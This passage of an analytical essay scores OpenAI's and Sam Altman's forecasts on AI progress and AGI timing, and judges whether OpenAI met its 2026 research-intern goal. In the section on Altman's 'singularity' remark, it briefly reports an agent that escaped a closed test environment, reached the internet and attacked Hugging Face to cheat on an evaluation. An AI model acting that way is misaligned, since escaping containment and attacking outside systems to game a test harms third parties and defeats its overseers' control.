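| One-on-one Dota solved | June 2017 | Late | 2.0 |
| Long-standing theorem proved | July 2017 | Late | Up to 3.1 |
| Programming contests won consistently | July 2017 | Late | At least 2.7 |
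| One-on-one bot beats all humans | July 2017 | Met, against professionals | 0.7 |
| Dota professionals beaten at The International | August 2017 | Late | 1.6 |
| Unrestricted Dota tournament | December 2018 | Abandoned | |
| Best competitive programmer | February 2025 | Met | 0.6 |
| Novel insights in 2026 | June 2025 | Met | Within the period |
| Very small discoveries in 2026 | November 2025 | Met | Within the period |
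| More significant discoveries from 2028 | November 2025 | Met | 0.4 |
| **Digital, open-ended** | | | |
| Adversarial examples solved | July 2017 | Missed | At least 68 |
| Convincing chatbots | July 2017 | Too vague to score | |
| AI safety solved in broad strokes | January 2018 | Missed | At least 2.9 |
| Programs read legal documents and give medical advice | March 2021 | Met | Within the period |
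| Agents join the workforce | January 2025 | Too vague to score | |

Of the 12 scorable predictions from 2017 and 2018, one came true on time. All five scorable predictions made since 2021 did. The predictions aren't independent, since three are about the same robot hand and three of the recent successes rest on the same mathematics results. The early predictions also come mostly from private emails, and people can be bolder with a funder than with the press. The recent ones are public statements that Altman and OpenAI chose to make, usually qualified with "may" or "likely".

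None of OpenAI's scorable predictions about physical tasks came true on time, which is the worst record of any category. An AI system can play thousands of years of Dota in a few months because the game runs on a computer, and it trains on the same game it will be tested on. A simulated hand only approximates a real one, and researchers have to find and deal with every error in the approximation. OpenAI's only recent prediction about robots isn't due until 2027, so there is no recent evidence that it has become better at predicting this kind of progress.

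Ease of checking seems to matter almost as much. A system that solves programming puzzles can make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass the tests, and a proof only has to be right once. A defence against adversarial examples has to work against every attack anyone might invent, so an encouraging result in July is weak evidence that the problem will be solved by August. Safety is hard to check for much the same reason. Altman's prediction about legal and medical software was also open-ended and still came true, but as worded it required much less.

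The kind of task can't explain everything, though. Even among digital tasks that are easy to check, most of the capabilities in the early predictions arrived late, while all of those in the recent ones arrived on time or early. This is partly because several recent predictions looked less than a year ahead, when OpenAI could already see how its next models were developing. AI progress has also sped up. In 2017, an optimistic forecaster had to wait for hardware, money and ideas that nobody had yet, whereas by 2025 capabilities could arrive sooner than an equally optimistic forecaster expected.

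OpenAI's forecasts of discovery have been wrong in both directions. Sutskever expected a major theorem by 2020, which was six years too early. In 2021 Altman predicted scientific discoveries after 2031, which was at least five years too late. In 2025 OpenAI predicted that the more significant ones would come earlier, in 2028, but that was still too late. Someone who had learned from the 2017 emails to triple OpenAI's timelines would have expected them in 2032, which is even further off.

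That last forecast is also the closest match in the table to the March 2028 goal. OpenAI made the two within nine days of each other, each for a date a little over two years away. The early discoveries are good evidence that the automated researcher isn't bound to be late just because OpenAI's older predictions were. But AI research is only partly like proving theorems. A computer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but it can't as easily check whether the question was worth asking, whether the experiment was fair, or whether the result will hold in a much larger model. A system that delivers whole research projects has to get those judgements right as well, and OpenAI has a much weaker record on such open-ended problems.

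## How have Sam Altman's remarks on AGI timing held up?

Predictions about AGI are hard to score because it is such an open-ended ability. Sam Altman has talked since 2015 about when AGI or superintelligence might arrive. Of the dates he has mentioned, only the end of 2025 has passed, and he may not have meant it as a forecast. Since 2024, he has moved his expected date for superintelligence several years earlier, and OpenAI has come to use "AGI" for less demanding things.

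### From a hundred years to a few thousand days

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 post on his personal blog, Altman called "superhuman machine intelligence" probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He thought it was "probably still somewhat far away", but because software that improves itself could speed up suddenly, he found it difficult to have strong opinions about whether it was "ten or one hundred years away". He wrote that researchers might be completely off track or one algorithm short. That range, from 2025 to 2115, is too wide to treat as a forecast. Altman was admitting that he didn't know, which was sensible in 2015.

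In December 2017, Sam Altman wrote *The Merge*, about when people would merge with machines or be surpassed by something smarter. He said most guesses in Silicon Valley fell between 2025 and 2075, but that range shouldn't be counted as his own prediction. He added only that it would probably happen "sooner than most people think". He also believed that the merge would be gradual and had already begun, since phones and social media were steering what people did and felt. Because the merge he described had already started and has no clear end, it can't be called late.

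The first statement with a time limit came on 22 May 2023, when Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that it was "conceivable" that within ten years, or by May 2033, AI would "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day. Six weeks later, OpenAI wrote in its Superalignment announcement, which Altman did not sign, that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". This was an earlier date for something harder, because the May post had described superintelligence as dramatically more capable than even AGI. The two statements don't contradict each other, since both only describe what might happen.

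In his essay *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, Altman wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)" (quoted in Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). He added that it might take longer.

The length of "a few thousand days" depends on what "a few" means. Two thousand days is about five and a half years and ends in March 2030. Three thousand days ends in December 2032, and 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, ends in June 2038. Al-Sibai made fun of the phrase in *Sam Altman Invents Bizarre New Unit of Time*, and she had a point, because counting in days makes the event sound close and the estimate sound precise, while these readings are more than eight years apart. By 5 December 2026, 803 days had passed. Altman said only that superintelligence was possible in that time, so he would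 not be proved wrong even if it hadn't arrived by June 2038.

### The answer about 2025

In November 2024, Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked Altman in an interview what he was excited about in 2025 and what was to come. Altman replied "AGI" and said he was excited for that. He then said he was expecting a child, and that this excited him more than anything ever had.

Altman's answer can reasonably be read as a prediction. Tan asked partly about what was coming, and Altman named AGI without hedging. He had also said in the interview that "We basically know what to go do" to achieve AGI. Lockwood, who keeps a list of AI predictions on his website, quotes that line and Altman's remark that part of the work involved "using current models in creative ways". Someone who thinks the remaining work is mostly engineering could well expect to finish it in a year. In his January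 post *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He was also running a company that needed investors to believe in AGI, and he must have known that people would repeat his answer.

However, Tan had also asked what Altman was excited about, and people can be excited about something without expecting it within the year. Altman went straight on to talk about his child, which suggests he was answering that half of the question. He also told Tan that building AGI would still take a huge amount of work. He had joked about the subject before, writing on Reddit in September 2023 that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, then editing the comment to say he was kidding.

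Altman's remarks over the next ten weeks are better evidence than his tone. At a New York Times conference on 4 December 2024, he gave no year but guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and that "it will matter much less". Heath, who reported the remarks for The Verge, saw this as an attempt to lower expectations.

TIME reported that in early January Altman told Bloomberg AGI would probably arrive during the coming US presidential term, which ends on 20 January 2029. This wording suggests he did not expect AGI within twelve months. Later that month, he told followers on X that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it in February, and that they should cut their expectations a hundredfold. Fortune (2025) traced the rumours he was trying to calm partly to teasers that OpenAI employees had posted.

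So Altman's answer to Tan was more likely a cheerful hope than a forecast, and the fairest mark is "too vague to score". If it does count as a forecast, it was a miss, because his own later remarks imply that OpenAI did not have AGI in 2025. Early in 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, as The Verge's post *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* recounts, he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs.

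### A term he dismissed and kept using

Altman spent much of 2025 playing down the term "AGI". In February, in his post *Three Observations*, he called it "a weakly defined term". In August, just after GPT-5 came out, he told CNBC that the term was not very useful because companies and individuals defined it differently. He said what mattered was that models kept getting more capable. In October he set research goals instead of a date for AGI.

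Meanwhile, Altman had become bolder about superintelligence. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He asked readers to imagine how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020, which implies that he thought the world more or less had AGI.

That September he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no extraordinarily capable models that could do things people could not. He also said that in "another couple of years" it would be very plausible for AI to make scientific discoveries that people could not make on their own, and that this would "start to feel like something we could properly call superintelligence" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

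OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, thirteen months later, might pass the test of being something humans would never have found. But mathematicians might have found a proof eventually, and nobody can show otherwise. The test is good for judging how impressive a result is, but poor for dating the arrival of superintelligence.

In February 2026, Altman said in a keynote at a summit in New Delhi that early forms of superintelligence could emerge within a couple of years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. He said that by the end of 2028, data centres could contain more of the world's intellectual capacity than exists outside them. He also predicted that superintelligence would do an executive's job better than he could (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*). That month,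 he also told an interviewer that AGI was "pretty close" and superintelligence "not that far off". He said, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought," and that he found this stressful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*.

By July, Altman was saying that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, then a new OpenAI model, was near the threshold, according to 龙's paraphrase in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of a podcast. On the same podcast, Altman admitted that he was perhaps too confident about OpenAI's progress and its coming models. On another podcast that month he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and "This is the moment".

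The singularity usually means the point at which AI overtakes people and progress becomes impossible to predict. In 2017 Altman suggested that people were dropping the word because it implied a single moment, while the change looked gradual. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the July remark with an incident the week before. An agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, objected that the agent was still pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI could shut it down. He thought a singularity would also need AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself.

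Lockwood also quotes an interviewer's account of Altman saying that OpenAI was "not quite yet" at AGI, but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Lockwood lists predictions by year, latest first, and places this one above those for 2025, so the year is almost certainly 2026. That makes it the nearest date Altman has given, less than four weeks away. But the system would be internal and Altman would decide what to call it, so the public could learn only whether he had called it AGI.

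At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", but also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". According to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), Altman had said on a podcast only days earlier that AGI was "like an irrelevant marketing term". The post's byline belongs to a bot, so the quotation needs to be checked against a recording, though it is consistent with what Altman had told CNBC a year before.

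### What depended on the word

For years, OpenAI also had a contractual reason to be careful with the term "AGI". Microsoft, its largest investor, had the right to use only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Declaring AGI could therefore have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best models. The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’* explained what was at stake and mentioned a reported agreement between the companies that defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profit.

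A profit threshold can be measured, but it tracks commercial success. OpenAI would miss it with a brilliant system that it gave away, and might eventually meet it with a mediocre one that had few competitors. The threshold was also very different from the definition OpenAI gave the public.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made even Altman's casual remarks about AGI sensitive. When he used the term in *Three Observations*, he added a footnote saying he did not intend to alter or interpret the definitions in the companies' relationship. He said the footnote seemed silly, but he expected journalists to read something into the term without it.

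OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms on 28 October 2025, the same day as the livestream about the research goals. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and would now include models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The announcement did not include a definition of AGI for the panel to apply.

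When reporters asked Brockman in September 2026 whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he pointed out that the term was no longer a trigger in the contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI might as well use it as one.

Ending the trigger removed a bad incentive, since neither company now stands to gain or lose billions depending on how AGI is defined. It also removed the only outside body that would have had to decide whether OpenAI's claim to have reached AGI was right. Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without consequences for either company, so his remark is weaker evidence than a formal declaration would have been a year earlier.

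### Which remarks can still be scored

An "open" remark in the table has a deadline that is still ahead. The periods for "a couple of years" assume two years.

| Remark | Made | Period ends | Hedge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman machine intelligence ten or a hundred years away | 2015 | None | No strong opinion | Impossible to score |
| The merge comes sooner than most people think | December 2017 | None | "Probably" | Impossible to score |
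| AI exceeds experts in most domains | May 2023 | May 2033 | "Conceivable" | Open |
| Superintelligence this decade (OpenAI, not signed by Altman) | July 2023 | End of 2029 or 2030 | "Could" | Open |
| Superintelligence in a few thousand days | September 2024 | March 2030 to June 2038 | "Possible" | Open |
| "AGI", when asked about 2025 | November 2024 | End of 2025 | None | Expired, and a miss if it was a forecast |
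| AGI sooner than most people think | December 2024 | None | "My guess" | Impossible to score |
| AGI during the presidential term | January 2025 | January 2029 | "Probably" | Open |
| Discoveries people could not make alone | September 2025 | About September 2027 | "Very plausible" | Open |
| Models that do things people cannot | September 2025 | 2030 | "Very surprised" if not | Open |
| Early forms of superintelligence | February 2026 | About February 2028 | "Could" | Open |
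| Most intellectual capacity in data centres | February 2026 | End of 2028 | "Could" | Impossible to score |
| AGI "pretty close", then very close | February and July 2026 | None | None | Impossible to score |
| An internal system he would call AGI | 2026 | End of 2026 | None | Open |

The remark about data centres has a clear date, but nobody knows how to measure the world's intellectual capacity. Data centres might have pulled ahead years ago in calculations per second, yet they might be far behind in the number of good decisions they make.

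Only one of Altman's remarks on AGI timing has expired, and that one is disputed, so we can't calculate a slip ratio or a base rate. People who call him a proven failure at predicting AGI are relying on that remark, a single word to Tan. His admirers have just as little evidence, because none of his remarks about AGI itself has come true in a way that a sceptic would have to accept.

Altman's presidential-term remark is the most useful of those whose dates haven't passed, because he said "probably", which means better-than-even odds. If January 2029 passes without AGI, that will count against him a little. A missed date would hardly count against him where he said only "conceivable" or "possible".

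### Does the date keep receding?

A common complaint about AI forecasts is that they always put AGI a few years away. If that were true of Altman's forecasts, the wait he predicts would stay about the same length from year to year.

Altman's expected date for superintelligence appears to have hardly moved. In May 2023, he and his co-authors gave ten years for AI that exceeds experts in most domains. In September 2024, he gave "a few thousand days". If that means 3,000 days, it ends in December 2032, only five months before the ten years run out. Lockwood describes the second estimate as shorter, but on this reading it is shorter mainly because 16 months had passed.

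Altman's timeline has shortened, mostly after 2024. In February 2026 he spoke of "early forms" of superintelligence arriving in a couple of years, which means early 2028. That wait was about eight years shorter than the one he had given 33 months earlier. Part of the drop comes from the wording, since early forms should arrive before full superintelligence. But he also said outright that the takeoff would be faster than he had thought. By his own account, he and his colleagues discussed superintelligence a decade ago without expecting to live to see it.

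There is one small sign, however, that Altman's date is slipping. He said "a couple of years" in both September 2025 and February 2026, so the implied date slipped five months, from September 2027 to February 2028. The phrase is too rough for this to prove anything, and he was describing slightly different achievements. The slippage would start to matter if he were still saying "a couple of years" in 2028.

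The complaint is more justified for AGI. Altman implied in June 2025 that AI was close to it, said so in February 2026, and called it very close in July. Because "close" gives no date, he can repeat it indefinitely. In his defence, models improved enormously over those 13 months, so "close" may have been true each time, and AGI may have been closer by the end. His claim to Forbes is harder to defend, because he had to withdraw it within days.

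### Can any date fail?

The other criticism is that OpenAI changes what AGI means so that it can declare success whenever it likes. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that experts have often accused the company of moving the goalposts and watering down its original goal. The definitions OpenAI and Altman have used differ a great deal, and whether AGI exists in December 2026 depends on which one a reader picks. The verdicts here are rough judgements.

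| Definition of AGI | Used | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter, 2018 | No |
| AI systems generally smarter than humans | OpenAI, February 2023 | Disputed |
| Able to generate $100 billion in profit | Reported agreement with Microsoft | No |
| Does what very skilled people in important jobs can do | Altman to Bloomberg, January 2025 | In some jobs |
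| Tackles increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields | Altman, February 2025 | Yes |

The February 2025 definition of AGI is much weaker than the charter's. It requires only human-level ability in "many fields", whereas the charter requires better-than-human ability at most valuable work. It also drops the autonomy requirement. Altman introduced it with "generally speaking we mean", as though OpenAI had always used the word that way. A month earlier, he had written of AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and TIME paired that phrase with the older, stricter definition.

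Altman could reply that critics also move the goalposts. In his 2015 post he complained of a "bad habit" of deciding, once a program gets good at chess or the quiz show Jeopardy, that the problem was never that hard. That still happens, and tightening the definition of AGI after every success is no fairer than loosening it. Altman has also been open about how vague the term is, which is more honest than pretending it is precise.

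Those are good reasons to stop using the term, but they don't justify using it only when it is convenient. In August 2025, after GPT-5's awkward launch, Altman said AGI was not a very useful term. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's president used it to introduce a new model. Neither offered a test that the earlier model failed and the later one passed.

A date can fail if readers hold it to the definition Altman was using when he gave it, so the criticism is right about the risk but goes too far in concluding that no date can ever fail. For his remark about the presidential term, which ends in January 2029, that definition is the one he gave Bloomberg in the same interview, about AI doing the work of very skilled people in important jobs. He admitted that he did not yet have precise answers to several questions, including whether AI had to do the whole job or only part of it, how autonomous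 it had to be, and whether it had to match the best people in a field or only very good ones.

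## Did OpenAI meet its September 2026 research intern goal?

On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". The evidence supports this claim under the wording Jakub Pachocki used when he set the goal in October 2025, though nearly all of that evidence comes from OpenAI. But the company described the intern in several ways during the year, and some descriptions required more independence than others. If the intern had to do several days' work without help, the public evidence is not enough to tell whether OpenAI had one by the deadline.

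### How the description changed

On the October livestream, Pachocki said the interns had to meaningfully speed up OpenAI's researchers, using a lot of computing power. Altman described the goal as "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant". Neither said which tasks the intern would do or how long those tasks would be.

By March 2026, the goal included the length of task the intern should handle. MIT Technology Review described the intern as a system that would take on a few specific research problems by itself. According to The Decoder, Pachocki told the magazine that people could "delegate tasks" to it that would take a person a few days. He had recently become willing to let AI write code for his experiments, because it finished in a weekend what used to take a week, but he still wouldn't let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

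In April the host of a podcast from the investment firm Redpoint asked him how he would know that OpenAI had reached the goal. In the transcript, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), he gave no test but said an intern would differ from a full researcher in how long it could work "mostly autonomously", or in how specific its instructions had to be. He expected to be able to hand a system particular technical ideas that year, such as a way to improve a model or a different way to run an evaluation, but not to tell it to go and solve alignment. He thought OpenAI had the pieces for the first kind of task and mostly needed to put them together.

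Under the September definition, a research intern was a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Some of this wording only clarifies the goal. "Well-defined" matches what Pachocki had said in April about specific instructions. "A few days" arguably makes the October goal harder, since he had said that models at the time could handle tasks of about five hours, and a system that could handle eight-hour tasks might already have sped up his colleagues' work. He had also given that length publicly six months before the deadline, so OpenAI did not invent it to fit the result.

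The phrase "under human direction" replaced "by itself" and "mostly autonomously". If direction means that a researcher chooses the task and reads the result, little has changed, since Pachocki always expected people to choose the tasks. But the phrase also covers a researcher who corrects the agent every half hour, and a system that needed correcting that often would not have met the March description.

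OpenAI's definition also didn't require agents to speed up research. An agent can complete a task without saving anyone time if explaining the task and checking the answer take as long as doing it. OpenAI did argue elsewhere in the post that agents were speeding up its research.

None of the four descriptions included a success rate. A system that "can" carry out three-day tasks might finish one in ten of them or nine in ten.

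Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, used a test closer to the usual meaning of "intern". When The Information asked him in July about progress toward the goal, he said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. This is one employee's opinion of his employer's product, and OpenAI never required the model to pass this test, but at least one person who would have to work with the intern thought it was good enough two months before the deadline.

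### What the usage figures count

OpenAI's researchers used coding agents much more as 2026 went on. At the start of the year the median researcher made only modest use of them. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, puts the median at $14 a day in late March, so it rose fortyfold in under five months.

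These amounts are based on API prices, which are what an outside customer would pay, not OpenAI's own costs. They also reflect both the quantity of work and its price. Willison noticed that median spending stayed at about $150 to $165 a day through June and into July, then rose sharply. His best guess was that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, some of the increase may come from enthusiasm for a better model, and some may come from a higher price for each token, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

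OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The median therefore doesn't describe a typical scientist, and the gap between $600 and $7,000 may partly reflect different jobs. Kahn interpreted it as a gap between the few people comfortable running many agents and the majority who use them sparingly, which is probably also part of the explanation.

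The most quoted figure is that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI added up its agents' running time, counted every eight hours as a workday, and compared the total with the time its people worked. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the human total.

Kahn misread the figure when he began his article by writing that agents were producing more than three days of "research output" for each day of human work. The figure measures runtime, which is an input, like the hours on a timesheet. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly explains that it shows how much work OpenAI is handing to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

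A little arithmetic makes the number less startling. For each eight-hour day that a person works, the agents run for

3.1 × 8 = 24.8 hours

which is about what one agent would log if nobody ever switched it off. Tunguz compares this to a factory adding a second and third shift. The real pattern is surely less even, with some people running many agents at once and others hardly any.

Runtime can also move in the opposite direction from output. If one agent finds a bug in two hours and another follows a false lead and takes six, the slower agent adds three times as much runtime for the same bug. Setting three agents on one problem and keeping the best answer also triples the runtime. A model that worked twice as fast would halve the ratio without reducing the amount of research done.

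Even if all of the agents' runtime is useful, research doesn't speed up in proportion, because people still have to do the rest of the work. Suppose a ten-day project takes six days of coding and running experiments and four days of deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If agents did the six days' work instantly, the project would still take four days, so it would go 2.5 times as fast, however many hours the agents logged. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, so overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics".

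### Signs of useful work

The number of experiments is closer to research output. In August, OpenAI's active experimenters each ran more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, as use of Codex, its coding agent, also grew. But OpenAI noted that its available computing power had also grown a lot, and researchers with more computing power run more experiments with or without agents. Experiments that are easier to set up may also be worth less on average, because researchers think harder about whether to run one that takes a week to set up.

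Researchers asking each other for help less often is less glamorous evidence, but more convincing. Posts fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the questions. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance drop, and one stopped holding them (not several, as Kahn reported). People don't usually stop asking colleagues for help unless they are getting it somewhere else. The change saves time for both the person asking and the person who used to answer, and nobody at OpenAI had an obvious reason to stage it.

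OpenAI also sorted the agents' tokens by type of work, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, the agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs and other experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

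Token counts probably understate planning, since a decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, while its code might run to thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI stated separately that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. An intern isn't expected to set a laboratory's agenda, so this doesn't count against the intern goal, though it would count heavily against a claim to have built the researcher.

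### How often the agents succeeded

The agents' success on real tasks is the best and most complicated evidence OpenAI offered. OpenAI had an AI system review researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several task lengths.

The rates exclude tasks whose outcome OpenAI could not establish. For example, if 40 of 100 sessions clearly succeeded, 10 clearly failed and 50 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 40 out of 50, or 80%. The true rate could be anything from 40%, if all the unclear sessions failed, to 90%, if they all succeeded.

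The unclear cases are also unlikely to be a random selection. It's much harder to tell whether an analysis drew the right conclusion than whether a program runs. In his essay of the same day, Pachocki wrote that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. If so, OpenAI's agents should look best on the tasks it could score. The upward trend is probably real, but it is stronger evidence of progress in coding than in judgement.

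OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. It wrote that agents "still require significant human steering to be successful", and that they need more steering as tasks become more complex.

This figure covers only tasks that succeeded, so Tunguz is wrong to treat it as a factory's "scrap rate" of about 50% and halve the agents' useful work. If agents attempt 100 such tasks and succeed at 60, 33 with help and 27 without, none of the 60 is scrap. The success rate for unaided work in this example is 27%, but it can't be calculated from the figure, which leaves out the tasks that failed.

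An intervention might be a researcher answering a quick question or finding that the agent had spent the afternoon on the wrong problem. One intervention also counts the same as ten. Human interns ask questions too, so the number would be much more informative beside the same number for doctoral students on similar tasks. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) joked that anyone who has managed an intern would find it familiar, then concluded more seriously that a system needing this much guidance is a very good tool.

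The bigger gap is that the definition includes tasks of a few days, while four to eight hours is at most one working day. OpenAI's charts break results down by task length, but its written case gives intervention figures only for tasks of a day or less. If agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, they presumably need more on a three-day task than on a six-hour one. This is the weakest part of OpenAI's argument, because the multi-day tasks separate the intern from an ordinary coding assistant.

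The success figures stop in July, about when median spending began to rise sharply. If Willison is right about the cause of that rise, the figures mostly describe older models, and OpenAI's September system was better than the one it measured, which strengthens the case that it met the goal.

### OpenAI as its own judge

Gear Live rightly complained that OpenAI chose the goal and defined it, then "took the measurements, and published the grade." Gear Live thought the metrics were probably accurate, but pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could check them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* sensibly attributed the claim to OpenAI.

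OpenAI has a decent defense for judging its own goal. In the livestream transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A*, Pachocki introduced the dates as "our internal goals", shared for transparency. Teams often judge their own plans, and OpenAI didn't have to report on this one. When it did, it described its methods and included facts that hurt its case: the interventions, the tiny share of planning, and the growth in computing power that makes the count of experiments harder to interpret. These disclosures suggest that it wanted more than a triumphant headline, and reporters used them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported both the interventions and the planning share.

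That candour is a good reason to trust the figures, but a weaker reason to trust the grade, which depends on a definition that OpenAI completed only at the end. OpenAI could easily have written a paragraph in October 2025 giving the tasks, the acceptable amount of help and a minimum success rate. It also became harder to call this only a planning goal once Altman was telling developers, later in September, that OpenAI had predicted the intern and got it.

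Outsiders would soon be able to check the claim in part by giving GPT-6 Astra research tasks of their own, since OpenAI had begun releasing the model three days earlier. But they couldn't reproduce the setting, which included OpenAI's private code, its chips, and an allowance that comes to thousands of dollars a day for some staff. In *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink treats early access to models and large budgets for running them as a competitive advantage. Both also make the claim harder for outsiders to test.

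Gear Live suggested ignoring the usage figures and watching whether OpenAI ships better models faster than before. That is a poor test of the intern, even though better models are what people care about. More chips could also speed up releases, safety work such as the training pause that summer could slow them, and a model may launch months after the research behind it.

### The score under each description

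The marks below are an outside reader's, based mostly on OpenAI's data, and they stand as of December 2026.

| Description | What it asks for | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Meaningfully speeds up OpenAI's researchers | Met |
| March 2026 | Takes on a few specific problems by itself, with tasks of a few days | Unresolved |
| April 2026 | Works mostly autonomously on specific technical ideas, for an unstated time | Met, for tasks of up to a day |
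| September 2026 | Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them a few days long | Met, with OpenAI's word for the longest tasks |

The goal should be judged by its October wording, because that is the goal OpenAI set. That wording sets a low bar, although a strict scorer could call it too vague because Pachocki never said how much acceleration would be meaningful. Researchers had gone from using agents occasionally to relying on them every day, and had largely stopped taking certain problems to their colleagues. Many thought their work was going faster. People can misjudge their own productivity, and OpenAI published no comparison between similar teams with and without agents. But the goal would have failed only if researchers were wrong about nearly all of the speedup they perceived.

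Whether the agent fits the April description depends on the word "mostly". If a researcher steps in once during a task that would take a person most of a day, the agent has still done most of it alone. In a sizeable minority of the successful tasks of that length, no one intervened at all. Pachocki set no minimum task length, so a day is long enough.

The September definition includes human direction, so the interventions hardly matter. A system that can do a day's work with some steering can plausibly do three days' work with more steering, if a researcher checks on it each morning. So OpenAI's claim about the longest tasks is believable even without a published number.

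The same evidence isn't enough to show that OpenAI met the March version of the goal, which required the intern to work by itself. OpenAI's October mathematics results make it more likely that the company had such a system by the end of September, since the model worked mostly from single prompts and some of the problems would have taken a mathematician far longer than a few days. But they don't settle the question, because the intern was meant to do AI research, which is harder to check than proofs.

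OpenAI announced the result 313 days after the livestream, and the end of September was 337 days after it. The slip ratio is therefore at most 313 ÷ 337, or 0.93, and slightly lower if the system was good enough before the announcement. OpenAI could settle whether it also met the March description by publishing how many research tasks of two days or more its agents had finished without human intervention by 30 September.

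## What does evidence from outside the record say about March 2028?

From the end of September 2026, OpenAI had 18 months to turn an intern that carries out well-defined tasks into a researcher that delivers larger projects. Outside evidence is mixed on whether that is enough time. In mid-2026, independent researchers gave AI agents open-ended research to do, and the agents did badly. But models are improving quickly, and some forecasters now expect AI more capable than OpenAI's planned researcher to arrive before the March 2028 deadline.

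### From intern to researcher

A researcher has to choose problems. Under Pachocki's October 2025 wording, a person could still give the system a large project, but the system would have to break it into smaller questions and decide which deserved weeks of computing.

It would also have to judge results, which means telling a real improvement from luck, noticing when an experiment can't answer the question, and dropping an idea that isn't working. OpenAI's staff still did most of this in September 2026.

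Finally, it would have to work for weeks without correction, whereas people had stepped in during more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Long projects are unforgiving because small daily risks add up. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through a working day without a mistake that a person has to fix. Its chance of getting through three weeks, or 15 working days, is

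0.9¹⁵ = 0.21

To have even odds of lasting three weeks, the agent would need about a 95.5% chance of getting through each day. This assumes that each day is independent and that the agent never catches its own mistakes. An agent that did catch them could last much longer, so better judgement would also help it work alone.

Epoch AI rates more than sixty research tasks from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates them, using the scheme that OpenAI used to sort its agents' work. Repeating the ratings every few months would give outsiders a rough way to follow progress. But the ratings are Epoch AI's own estimates, and a high average could hide a low score on a task that every project needs.

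### Two tests of open-ended research

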